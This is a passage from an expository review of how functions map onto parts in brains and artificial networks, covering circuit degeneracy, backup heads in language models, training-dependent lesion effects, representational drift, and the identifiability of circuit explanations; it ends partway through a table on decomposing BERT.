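The best-known demonstration in neuroscience concerns the pyloric rhythm of crabs and other crustaceans. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable activity. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a more recent set of model circuits that all fired in the same order, even though 7 of their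 15 parameters covered more than 94 per cent of the range allowed.

A circuit has many more adjustable properties than its rhythm has measurable features, so many different settings must produce similar rhythms. In the simplest case, a cell's response might depend only on the product of a synapse's strength and the cell's excitability. A strength of 2 and an excitability of 3 would then produce the same response as a strength of 3 and an excitability of 2.

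Simulations show what a circuit could do, but Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned in *Models wagging the dog* whether a database of models can establish how animals are actually built. Recordings are consistent with the simulations. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reports that animals with structural differences in this system have the same rhythm.

Two circuits may also be equivalent over one range of conditions but not over a wider one. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* notes that pyloric circuits that normally keep the same stereotyped rhythm "crash" in different ways at extreme temperatures.

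These results are not evidence against localising functions, although they are sometimes used that way. Every version of the model had the same three cells with the same jobs, so someone who knew only the rhythm could still say correctly which cells produced it, even though they could not work out the strengths of the synapses.

### Backups in language models

In language models, by contrast, removing one part can change which other parts matter. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer of a model recalling facts, another layer increased its effect and partly compensated. Such self-repair is surprising because models don't lose layers in ordinary use and aren't trained to compensate for missing ones. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across several models, but it was incomplete, noisy and much stronger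 for some attention heads than for others.

GPT-2 should complete the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads are largely responsible for producing the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

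A backup that does nothing in the intact model is hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a part's activity, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Attribution patching belongs to this family of scores. They therefore rank each head by

effect of removing it once the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

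They tested the ranking by calculating how often a randomly chosen backup comes above a randomly chosen other head, which would be half the time by chance. With their score, this happened 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads, chosen to cause similar damage, the figure fell to 40 per cent. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

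### A switch or a counterweight?

"Backup" suggests a part that waits until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are at work all along. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this core, they varied the strength of its signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of another part of the model to the correct verdict mostly followed a straight line:

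contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core's signal is absent, and γ describes how the part responds to that signal. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it opposes the core.

An invented counterweight with an own contribution of 3 and a γ of −3 can look exactly like a dormant backup:

| Strength of the core's signal | Counterweight | Switch that turns on below 0.25 |
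|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 |

Ordinary ablation compares only the first row with the last, so it cannot distinguish the two. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to strengths of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted the new values well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 responded reliably to the core, 52 of them as counterweights. In GPT-2's circuit for names, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, all as counterweights.

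The size of γ was also partly predictable from the weights alone, since parts whose input weights aligned better with the core's output tended to have a larger γ (rank correlation 0.73). The wiring therefore gave a fair indication of which parts would compensate, even though those parts might have no effect in the intact model.

The evidence for a standing counterweight is good but narrow. The researchers chose parts whose weights link them to words for "true" and "false", and the straight line fails when they push the core's signal far beyond its normal range. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 did not follow it. In other tasks, some of the compensation could still come from parts that switch on.

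### When is a scattered substrate not one module?

A module's elements must depend on each other more than on the rest of the system. Scattered elements can meet this condition, but several findings would show that it isn't met.

A subspace would fail as a module if random maps or shuffled answers separated the functions just as well, or if removing it damaged unrelated tasks as much as its own. It would also be a poor candidate if its directions changed whenever the experimenter picked a different task for comparison. The tanh networks pass the test against random maps and shuffled answers. The other two tests need experiments on more than two tasks at a time.

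When a part is reused, the number of behaviours it serves matters less than whether one rule describes what it does in all of them. The rule must be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. If the part responded differently to the same inputs in different tasks, and no further input explained the difference, it would be misleading to treat it as one functional module.

The main heads and backups in GPT-2 make a stronger case for being one module than their positions suggest. Losing both does far more harm than the separate losses, and removing other heads does not reveal the same backups. But the dependence may run mostly one way, because a counterweight responds to the core, while a core in an earlier layer cannot respond to the counterweight within the same step. The case would also weaken if the same heads compensated for many unrelated circuits, since they would then be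 a shared resource. *The Hydra Effect* left open whether the same heads act as replacements in different contexts. Researchers could use Gong's score to help answer this by removing the main heads of many circuits and comparing the backups that appear.

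## Do the parts that carry a function depend on the system's history?

Two animals can perform a task equally well but need different parts of the brain for it, because they learned different things beforehand. This is history dependence, in which the same function relies on different parts of a system depending on what the system went through earlier.

History can affect which parts carry a function in three ways. Earlier learning can determine which parts come to carry it. The substrate may then keep changing while behaviour stays constant. Events in the last few seconds or hours can also determine which parts the system uses now. In each case, a lesion result from one animal may not hold for another, or for the same animal at another time.

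### Earlier training and the visual cortex

The middle temporal area (MT) of the visual cortex is a standard example of a specialised area. McGill University describes patients with damage to MT who see stationary objects clearly but cannot see motion. Yet in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, Liu and Pack (2017) found that silencing MT with a drug either severely impaired monkeys' judgements of the direction of moving patterns or had almost no detectable effect, depending on the monkeys' recent training. Stimulating MT electrically could likewise either bias the judgements or only make them noisier.

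Practice with moving dots made MT necessary for judging the motion of striped patterns, as Arlt, Barroso-Luque and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*. Practice can also have the opposite effect. In *Fine discrimination training alters the causal contribution of macaque area MT*, Chowdhury and DeAngelis found that monkeys needed MT to make coarse judgements of depth only if they had never practised fine ones.

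In both studies, the activity of MT neurons stayed the same although the need for them changed, so recording only from MT would not have revealed the change. Liu and Pack conclude that training shifts the rest of the brain between relying on MT and relying on lower-level visual areas for motion information.

*Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning* describes a similar result in people. Magnetic pulses disrupted either the human counterpart of MT or another visual area, V3A. Before training, disrupting MT impaired judgements when only 40 per cent of the dots moved together, and disrupting V3A impaired them when all the dots did. After people practised with dots that all moved together, disrupting V3A impaired both judgements, and disrupting MT impaired neither.

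### A simple maze after a harder one

Arlt and colleagues tested whether more abstract kinds of learning have similar effects. Mice ran on a ball through a virtual Y-shaped maze, where horizontal or vertical bars on the walls indicated which way to turn for a reward. In the simple task, the bars stayed visible throughout. In the delay task, they disappeared partway through the maze. In the switching task, the rule linking the bars to the turns reversed several times per session without warning.

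One group of mice learned only the simple task. Two other groups became experts at the delay or switching task, then did only the simple task for 14 daily sessions. On some trials, the researchers shone light on the brain to activate inhibitory neurons, which silenced the surrounding area. They targeted the posterior parietal cortex, which is thought to help turn what an animal sees into a plan for movement, and the retrosplenial cortex, which supports navigation and spatial memory.

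| Training before the test | Correct with parietal cortex silenced | Correct with retrosplenial cortex silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task only (4 mice) | 90% | 77% |
| Delay task, then simple task (5 mice) | 67% | 62% |
| Switching task, then simple task (5 mice) | 67% | 61% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Without silencing, the groups did equally well, and mice from the harder tasks performed at a high level from their first simple session. The difference therefore can't be explained by some mice finding the simple task harder. Silencing parietal cortex had an effect throughout both weeks. Silencing retrosplenial cortex did too in the delay group, but in the switching group its effect was strongest in the first week.

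When the mice only had to run towards a visible target, silencing these areas had a similarly small effect whatever the mice had learned before, so harder training did not make the areas necessary for every task. Neurons in both areas distinguished the two kinds of trial better in mice with switching experience, though this comparison involved only five mice.

Some differences in training have no such effect. *Fully autonomous mouse behavioral and optogenetic experiments in home-cage* describes mice that learned a touch task in an automated cage, without an experimenter. Silencing their touch cortex or a frontal motor area disrupted the task much as expected from earlier work with hand-trained mice.

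### A moved substrate or a new strategy?

Training can also change how an animal solves a task, which can look as if the function has moved to a different substrate. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, some rats learned to choose a location using a map-like (allocentric) strategy, while others used a strategy based on their own body's position (egocentric). Silencing part of the hippocampus while the rats waited in the start box worsened the later choices of the map-like group but not those of the other group. Both groups had to choose the right place, but they were computing different things, so it would be misleading to say that one function had two substrates.

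The same worry applies to the maze experiments. Mice that had learned the switching task could return to the reversed rule within a single session, even after two weeks without it. They might have treated the simple rule as provisional, which would require an extra computation. Mice from the delay task might have kept memorising the bars although they no longer needed to.

Arlt and colleagues have some evidence against the first possibility. Silencing parietal cortex between trials did not slow the mice's recovery after a rule switch, so the area did not seem to be needed for updating the rule. It might still have helped the mice apply a rule they regarded as provisional. Changing the bars halfway through the maze could test whether the mice were still memorising them, since a mouse relying on memory should stay on course, unlike one that keeps consulting the bars.

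### Which cells store a memory

History can also act on a much finer scale than a brain area. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* describes a 2007 experiment in which Jin-Hee Han and colleagues tested whether a neuron's condition just before learning affects its chance of storing a memory. They used a virus to raise the level of the protein CREB in some neurons of the lateral amygdala, a region involved in emotional memories, in mice. The mice then learned to fear a tone.

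A day later, the mice heard the tone again, and the researchers examined their brains for the products of *Arc*, a gene that neurons switch on when they are active. Neurons with extra CREB were three times as likely as their unmodified neighbours to have switched on *Arc*.

This shows that the modified neurons took part in recall, but not that the memory depended on them. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* reports a later experiment in which silencing such neurons only during testing substantially but reversibly impaired the mice's memory. CREB also lowered the neurons' firing threshold, which suggests that they were more likely to store the memory because they were more excitable.

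Two further findings support this explanation. *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms for Trapping and Activating Emotional Memories* reports that raising excitability by other means also makes neurons more likely to join a fear memory. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* reports that, without any artificial boost, hippocampal neurons that are more excitable just before an animal enters a new place are more likely to become place cells, which fire at particular locations.

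Two mice with identical training could therefore store the same memory in different cells because different cells were excitable at the time. A list of the cells from one mouse would not identify the cells in the other, but researchers might still find them in both mice by looking for the cells that were most excitable before learning.

### Skills that no longer need the motor cortex

*Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015) reports that rats needed some parts of the brain to learn a skill but not to perform it. The rats had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, which took them 10,000 to 15,000 trials to learn, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015). Each rat filled the interval with its own odd routine, such as scratching the wall, and then repeated it almost exactly.

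After the researchers destroyed the motor cortex on both sides of the brain, the rats performed the same routines on the first day of testing. But rats that lost the motor cortex before training never mastered the task, even after months of practice. Olveczky's (2015) slides on the work list 11 lesioned rats and 15 intact ones in this comparison.

Kawai and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex "tutors" circuits deeper in the brain. If so, those circuits could have stored the skill all along and needed the motor cortex only during learning, so the skill need not have moved out of the cortex. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, identified part of the pathway. Rats needed the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum, a deep structure, to learn a skill of this kind but not to perform it. Silencing the inputs from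 the thalamus to the striatum disrupted performance. This fits the tutoring account, but it doesn't rule out that the cortex stored a copy early in training.

Whether a skill becomes independent of the motor cortex also depends on what else the animal practises. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to press three levers in order. Six rats practised only one fixed sequence. Seven others practised a fixed sequence and, in separate sessions, followed lights that called for varying sequences. Before surgery, both groups performed the fixed sequence equally well and with similar movements.

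After motor cortex lesions, all but one of the first group returned to their earlier performance within a few days. The exception had used an unusually contorted posture. In the second group, performance of the fixed sequence fell to about chance level and did not recover with further training.

Mizes and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the deeper circuits can predict the next movement. If movement A always leads to B, a circuit that senses A can learn to trigger B. If a light determines whether B or C follows A, the circuit needs information from the cortex. They built an artificial network with one module for the motor cortex and another for the striatum, and trained it 20 times for each condition. The cortical module's share of the output shrank when the network learned a single sequence, but not when it also had to follow cues. Silencing this module after training had much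 the same effects as the lesions. The model predicts that the interference would disappear if the two tasks used different movements, such as lever presses and nose pokes.

### Permanent damage and temporary silencing

Other circuits may take over after permanent damage, so recovery doesn't prove that an animal never used the missing part. Kawai's rats are fairly convincing evidence against such a takeover, because they resumed their idiosyncratic movements on the first day of testing and had little opportunity to relearn them. The brief drop in Mizes's first group is more ambiguous. The researchers attribute it to general effects of surgery, and the rats returned to their original movements, but some relearning is possible.

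Temporary silencing gives the brain less time to compensate than permanent damage does, but it can exaggerate a part's importance. Suppose a neuron outside the cortex fires when its total input reaches 3. It gets a constant input of 2 from the cortex and an extra 2 from elsewhere when a movement is due. If the cortex suddenly falls silent, the neuron gets only 2 when a movement is due and cannot fire, even though the cortical input carried no information about when to move. After permanent damage, the neuron might lower its threshold to 1 over several days and work normally again.

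*Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015), which used temporary silencing, reports that trained animals needed the cortex to reach for and grasp food. This seems to contradict Kawai and colleagues. The difference may be due partly to the method and partly to the task. Grasping requires dexterity, and Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette that dexterous movements depend on the motor cortex. Results from temporary methods can also disagree with one another. *Deficits in decision making* notes that inactivating the lateral intraparietal area, which is active during visual decisions, has had inconsistent effects on monkeys' choices.

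These problems are less serious when researchers use the same intervention on two groups that differ only in their training. Arlt and colleagues silenced the same areas with the same light in every group. A disturbance in connected areas could explain their results only if that disturbance itself depended on earlier training. They also mixed silenced trials with normal ones, and the effects during the harder tasks appeared stable over dozens of sessions, so the mice did not seem to be learning to compensate.

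### Stable behaviour, changing neurons

The neurons active during a familiar behaviour can change over days and weeks, even without new damage or a new task. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain* describes mice that ran through the same virtual environment for five days. Of the 391 place cells identified on the first day, only 164 had the same preferred locations on the fifth.

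Drift can change what each neuron represents while preserving what the neurons represent together. Suppose neuron 1 carries a quantity a and neuron 2 carries b, and a month later they have swapped roles. When a = 3 and b = 1, their activities used to be 3 and 1 and are now 1 and 3. The difference between any two activity patterns stays the same size. But a downstream circuit that still reads a from neuron 1 will get 1 instead of 3, so it has to change too.

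*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) simulated artificial networks with purely linear units, changing their weights at random among settings that all gave the same overall function. The activity of the hidden units drifted, and a readout fitted to their original activity soon failed. The network's own output never changed, because its output weights changed along with the hidden units. If a brain works like this, some apparent instability could be simultaneous change on both sides of a connection.

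Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, followed drift on a much larger scale. They imaged over 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked around a figure-of-eight maze over 47 days. The similarity of the activity at the same place in two different sessions followed the curve

similarity = 0.505 × e^(−n/9.5)

where n is the number of sessions between them. According to this curve, similarity falls to about a third of its starting value after 9.5 sessions, or around 33 days. Four areas of the cortex drifted at similar rates, and sessions with unusually large or small changes in one area tended to have them in the others. The changes were consistent with a rotation of the joint activity, which preserves the differences between patterns, as the swap does.

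### Is the brain drifting, or the behaviour?

An animal that seems to behave the same way every day may be looking at different things. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 adults who viewed the same images in six sessions over two to four weeks. The places people looked at differed more between sessions that were further apart. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each image that people had looked at less and fed the results to an image-recognition network. The network's activity drifted too, even though its weights were fixed.

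Yuan and colleagues' experiment shows that shifts in gaze could cause drift, but it doesn't show that they cause most of it, because the researchers did not record from the participants' brains. When Peters and colleagues adjusted for position, speed, acceleration and the forces the mice exerted, the drift became only slightly slower, but those measurements don't include gaze. The reward also moved to the other side of the maze for the last four sessions, so the task changed.

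The strongest evidence that some drift is internal comes from the hippocampus. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) used virtual reality to control what mice sensed, and found that differences in the environment or behaviour had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. More excitable place cells drifted less, so excitability may affect both which cells join a representation and how long they stay in it.

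Researchers disagree about whether new learning causes drift. *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* (2025) argues that it must, because storing a new memory partly overwrites old ones. On that view, new experiences elsewhere should speed up drift in a familiar place. *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift* tested this prediction in mice and found the opposite. Experience still seems to matter in some way, because *Active experience, not time, determines within-day representational drift in dorsal CA1* (Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues, 2023) found that drift within a day depended on how much the mice experienced, not on how much time had passed.

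New learning can also change the neural activity behind an old skill without impairing the skill. In *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) used a brain-computer interface, which turns neural activity directly into an output. After learning a new task, the subjects performed the familiar one with altered activity that still suited the new task. Many patterns of activity can produce the same output, so the neurons could shift to one that served both tasks.

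Not every neuron drifts. The Transmitter's *Head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world* reports that cells encoding the direction of a mouse's head kept their tuning for weeks. Where drift does occur, it mostly undermines claims about individual cells. The hippocampus still represents places when its place cells change, but a list of the cells that represent one corner of a maze soon goes out of date.

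### The same stimulation at different moments

Recent events can also change, within seconds, what a group of neurons contributes. In an experiment by Bisley, Zaksas and Pasternak (2001), monkeys watched a pattern of moving dots, saw a second pattern after a 1.5-second delay, and indicated whether it moved in the same direction as the first. The researchers electrically stimulated the same place in MT at different stages of the task.

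When MT was stimulated while the first pattern was visible, the monkeys responded as if they had seen motion in a particular direction. Stimulation during the wait still disrupted performance, but the monkeys no longer treated it as a clear direction. The effect therefore depended on what the monkey had just seen and was now doing. The rest of the brain may respond differently to MT activity once the first pattern has gone, or the stimulation may add to different background activity in MT itself. The behavioural results alone can't distinguish these explanations.

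Hunger and training can have a similar influence over longer periods. In the grasping experiments, animals sometimes made a normal reaching movement just after cortical silencing ended, even with no food or signal present, but only if they had learned the task and were short of food. An experimenter who did the same to a well-fed animal could wrongly conclude that those neurons play no part in reaching.

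### Starting weights in artificial networks

Two artificial networks can differ in which parts they use even if they have the same design, the same training examples and the same final accuracy. A number called a seed usually determines their random starting weights. An invented network with two parallel routes shows how the starting weights can decide which route does the work:

output = p₁q₁x + p₂q₂x

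Here x is the input, p₁ and q₁ are the weights into and out of the first hidden unit, and p₂ and q₂ are those of the second. The strength of a route is the product of its two weights. Suppose the two weights in each route start equal. At each small training step, each weight changes in proportion to the other weight in its route times the error. Both routes therefore grow by the same percentage, so the ratio between their strengths never changes.

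| | Starting strengths | After learning to output x | After further training to output 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.09 and 0.01 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| Network B | 0.01 and 0.09 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 1.8 |

Both networks compute the same function, so no test of their behaviour would distinguish them. But removing the first route reduces network A's output by 90 per cent and network B's by only 10 per cent.

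Larger networks can also retain traces of their starting weights, such as the clusters that Filan and colleagues encouraged with random tags. But the training tasks can matter as well as the seed. In the model of Mizes and colleagues, they determined whether the cortical module remained necessary, and the pattern held on average over 20 training runs.

The order in which a network learns its tasks can also determine which weights it uses for each one. In Csordás and colleagues' shuffled-digit experiments, for example, the weights used for a task depended on which weights earlier tasks had left free. Driscoll and colleagues' networks reused dynamical motifs, which a network can do only if it has already formed them while learning earlier tasks.

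### What later training moves

Developers often fine-tune a finished network, meaning they train it further on new data. In the two-route example, fine-tuning mostly changes the route that already contributes most to the output. Network A gains 0.9 in its first route and 0.1 in its second. This gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to build on existing parts, but real networks have many more routes and competing tasks, so the example doesn't show that this always happens.

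*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) measured what changes when networks keep learning new tasks. In image-recognition networks, the later stages changed faster than the early ones, while the broad arrangement of the image classes remained recognisable. In recurrent networks, the timing of individual units' activity changed faster than their average activity. The amount and pattern of drift also depended on the learning rule, so two networks could retain the same old skills after further training but differ in how much the units supporting those skills had changed.

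*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) claims that findings about circuits in language models carry over between stages of training and between models of different sizes. The attention heads in a circuit may still change. If one head stops copying a name and another starts doing it in the same way, the algorithm stays the same but a list of its components becomes wrong. Researchers can test whether the algorithm, the heads or both persist by saving copies of a model during training and repeating the ablations on each copy. In a later copy, they can first remove the heads that mattered in the earlier one, then search again for heads that perform the same step.

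## Is one of the divisions the correct one?

When divisions by wiring, activity and behaviour disagree, one may be right and the others wrong, all may be right, or the system may have no fixed parts to find. The philosopher William Wimsatt discussed this problem in *Complexity and Organization* (1974). He started from Simon's remark that someone can believe in principle that the parts explain the whole and still, in practice, have to study a complex system as a whole.

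### Two kinds of complexity

Wimsatt later explained in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) that several partial descriptions, which he calls perspectives, can apply to the same system and pick out different parts. A system is descriptively complex if the boundaries of its parts do not coincide across perspectives. It is interactionally complex if variables from one perspective affect variables from another, so that neither set can be predicted on its own.

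A system can be descriptively complex without being interactionally complex, and vice versa. Suppose a building has gas heating, and each heating zone covers parts of several electrical circuits. The building is descriptively complex because the zones and circuits don't match, but interactionally simple because an engineer can work out the temperatures without a wiring diagram. Now suppose every room has its own circuit, with an electric heater and a thermostat. The boundaries coincide, but current and temperature affect each other, so the engineer needs both descriptions at once.

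The invented six-unit network was descriptively complex, because its wiring, activity and lesion groups all differed. The worm *C. elegans* is interactionally complex as well, because chemicals its neurons release can reverse the effect of a synapse. Mismatched boundaries are therefore a serious problem only when an investigator working from one perspective has left out something that changes the result.

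Wimsatt relates his analysis to three types of system that the biologist Richard Levins distinguished. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the parts, such as averages. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, the arrangement of the parts matters, but an engineer can learn everything about each part by studying it alone. In an evolved system, the subsystems have developed together and may not be clearly separable. Trained networks resemble evolved systems in this respect, since training adjusts all the weights together. Wimsatt studied evolved systems with the tools for composed ones, but from several perspectives at once.

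Even in a system that engineers fully understand, a function can also belong to no single part. Wimsatt's example is an oscillator, which needs a coil, a capacitor and a resistor connected in a closed loop to a voltage source. None of these components oscillates alone, but a theory of the circuit relates their properties to the circuit's frequency. A system can therefore be explained completely in terms of its parts even when no single part performs the function.

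### Localisation as a correctable hypothesis

Researchers who find a mismatch still have to decide what to change. Language and reasoning are a good test case because the evidence is mixed. Han and colleagues found that, in the language models they studied, overwriting the neurons for one language task harmed other language tasks but hardly affected other domains. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits and found that the overlaps did not separate tasks about the form of language from tasks that use language for something else.

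One response is to keep looking for a match between the functional and physical divisions. In the method described in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2018), a researcher splits a capacity into simpler ones and specifies the order in which they operate, then separately splits the system into physical components. Localisation is the assumption that each simpler capacity belongs to a particular component. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson treat this assumption as a hypothesis that guides research, and such a hypothesis can be useful even when it is wrong.

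The best argument for this approach is that a capacity can usually be split in several ways, any of which would be enough to produce it. Schierwagen credits this argument to Barbara Von Eckardt. For example, someone multiplying 12 by 15 might get 180 by adding up fifteen 12s or by adding 120 and 60. Finding one part of the system that holds 120 and another that holds 60 would be evidence for the second method.

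In the test case, a localiser might first hypothesise that one set of neurons handles language and another handles arithmetic. Suppose that damaging the language neurons then ruins performance on word problems such as "Ana has three apples and buys two", but not on "3 + 2". The localiser would revise the functions by splitting word problems into reading and adding. If the mismatch arose because the parts were whole blocks of weights, each of which may contain neurons for both language and arithmetic, the localiser would revise the parts instead.

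Schierwagen doubts the value of the approach, because a function may be spread over many components and a component may serve several functions. This is a good reason not to assume that components and functions match, but it is a weaker argument against testing whether they do. A greater danger is that researchers can save any failed hypothesis by redrawing a boundary. Each redrawn boundary should therefore lead to a new prediction, such as which other word problems can still be solved after the damage.

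Modules and functions could also match in a much weaker way, by number alone. McShea (2000), in *Functional complexity in organisms: Parts as proxies*, accepts that several functions of an organism may use the same part, but argues that organisms with more functions should still have more types of parts. If this were true of neural networks, counting a network's modules might indicate how many functions it has, but not which module does what.

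### Rebuilding the mental categories

Another response is to trust the physical evidence and replace the categories. People had words for language and reasoning long before anyone could record from a neuron, so there is no strong reason to expect those words to match the parts of a brain. The groups that Russell Poldrack's project found in data from psychological tests, for example, cut across the traditional labels. (Those data were behavioural, but brain data could be sorted in the same way.)

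For language models, someone revising the old domains would group many tasks by the neurons they need and name the groups afterwards. With Han's data, this would mostly reproduce the old domains, since the neuron-based clusters matched them fairly well. This is some evidence for the old domains, but the researchers chose the tasks to fit them and set the algorithm to find four clusters.

Anyone revising the categories would also have to justify the threshold for keeping neurons. The domains in Han's models became much less distinct as the researchers kept more neurons for each task. New categories based on a small set of neurons might not hold in a larger one, so researchers can't settle the categories using data from inside a network without deciding which data count.

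### Functions that cut across mechanisms

It may also be a mistake to expect the lists to match. The video games in the microprocessor experiment were separate programs even though they ran on the same transistors. Language and reasoning could likewise be separate functions that share all their neurons.

Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, defend a similar separation between a functional description and its physical implementation. They were replying to the neuroscientist Romain Brette, who objected to describing the brain as a code because a code implies a chain from input to encoder to decoder to output, whereas the parts of a brain influence each other in loops. Barack and Jaegle answer that the chain describes the functions, and that the physical system carrying them out need not have the same structure.

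On this view, researchers could find evidence for separate functions without looking at neurons. They might make word problems harder to read by using rare words, or harder to solve by adding steps. If the two changes had additive effects on reaction time, this would suggest that reading and reasoning are separate stages, whatever the anatomy.

Several functional descriptions may fit the same behaviour. If no physical finding could count against any of them, researchers could not tell one way of multiplying 12 by 15 from another. The functional states must therefore correspond to something physical, even if it is a scattered subspace instead of a patch of tissue.

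### Parts without a stable function

A more radical view is that the parts of a brain have no fixed functions. Barack and Jaegle describe Brette as arguing that functions belong to the whole organism, not to its components. They reply that biologists routinely assign functions to organs. The heart's function, for example, is to circulate blood for the sake of the whole animal.

This is a good answer to Brette's argument, but it doesn't show that a brain region contributes the same thing every time. De Wit and Matheson defend strong contextualism, the view that what a region computes depends on the task. Schierwagen goes further and concludes that nobody can understand complex cognitive systems by taking them apart, because their components interact too strongly and nonlinearly.

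Evidence from visual area MT gives this view some support, because whether monkeys needed MT for a task depended on their earlier training. Han and colleagues' results on language models mostly count against it, because neurons selected using one task also mattered for other tasks in the same domain. This would be hard to explain if a neuron's contribution changed arbitrarily from task to task. But those models had fixed weights, and the case for unstable parts is stronger for an animal that keeps learning.

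### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Researchers can check every candidate explanation of a very small artificial network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one meets a given set of criteria. Each explanation consists of a circuit and an account of what the circuit's units compute.

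Their main example was XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. The units of a network that computes XOR could have several interpretations. For example, an invented network has two hidden units, u = 1 + 2A − B and v = 1 + 2B − A. Its output is the amount by which u exceeds 2 plus the amount by which v exceeds 2.

| A | B | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
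| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

To read the units as logical signals, an investigator must choose a cut-off above which a unit counts as on:

| Cut-off | u is on for | v is on for | The output is 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | A without B | B without A | either unit is on |
| 1.5 | A | B | exactly one unit is on |
| 0.5 | everything except B without A | everything except A without B | either unit is off |

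All three readings fit every row of the first table, but an intervention can distinguish them. If the experimenter keeps both inputs on and changes u from 2 to 0, the value it has when only B is on, the output stays at 0. This is expected, because both units are still off with a cut-off of 2.5. The other two readings wrongly predict an output of 1.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. Starting with circuits, they ran every possible subset of the network by itself, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and listed the interpretations that fitted the units' activity. Starting with algorithms, they looked for places where an algorithm's intermediate steps matched the network's activity even after interventions like the one above.

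In a trained network with two hidden layers of three units each, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, with some for each. Interventions therefore did not narrow the explanations of this network to one.

The number of explanations grew rapidly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. The algorithm-first search found exactly one match in fewer than 2 per cent of the networks, and the circuit-first search never found exactly one. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

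These counts probably overstate the number of meaningfully different explanations. Two circuits may count as separate explanations even if they differ only by a connection that hardly matters, or if they run the same algorithm in different places. A circuit that works by itself also shows what its units can do, but not what they contribute when the rest of the network is present. Still, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing circuits by sparsity could not single out one explanation.

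Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A language model has far more to do than these networks, but it is also far larger, so the results don't show how many explanations would fit its behaviour.

### Decomposition by preserved behaviour

A network can be divided without starting from its layers and attention heads. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026), Lee, Seong and colleagues call a decomposition valid if the parts together preserve the network's behaviour. They concentrate on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change would alter the network's answer. For example, a news story that a network scores 5.1 for sport and 5.0 for business is close to the boundary between the two.

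They built one part for each class by learning which units to keep, without changing the weights. The part with the highest score for its own class determined the answer. To pass, a decomposition had to meet three conditions:

- The parts together disagree with the original network on at most 10 per cent of the inputs closest to a boundary, after allowing for sampling error.
- No two parts overlap by more than 0.5, measured as the units in both divided by the units in at least one.
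- Each part leaves out at least 30 per cent of the original network.

The researchers applied this test to BERT, a language model, on two text-sorting tasks. They also tried Wanda, an existing method that removes the weights it scores as least important.

| Method | Task | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned selection of units | DBPedia (14 classes) | 5% | 0.36 | yes |
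| Learned selection of units | AG News (4 classes) | 21% | 0.40 | no |
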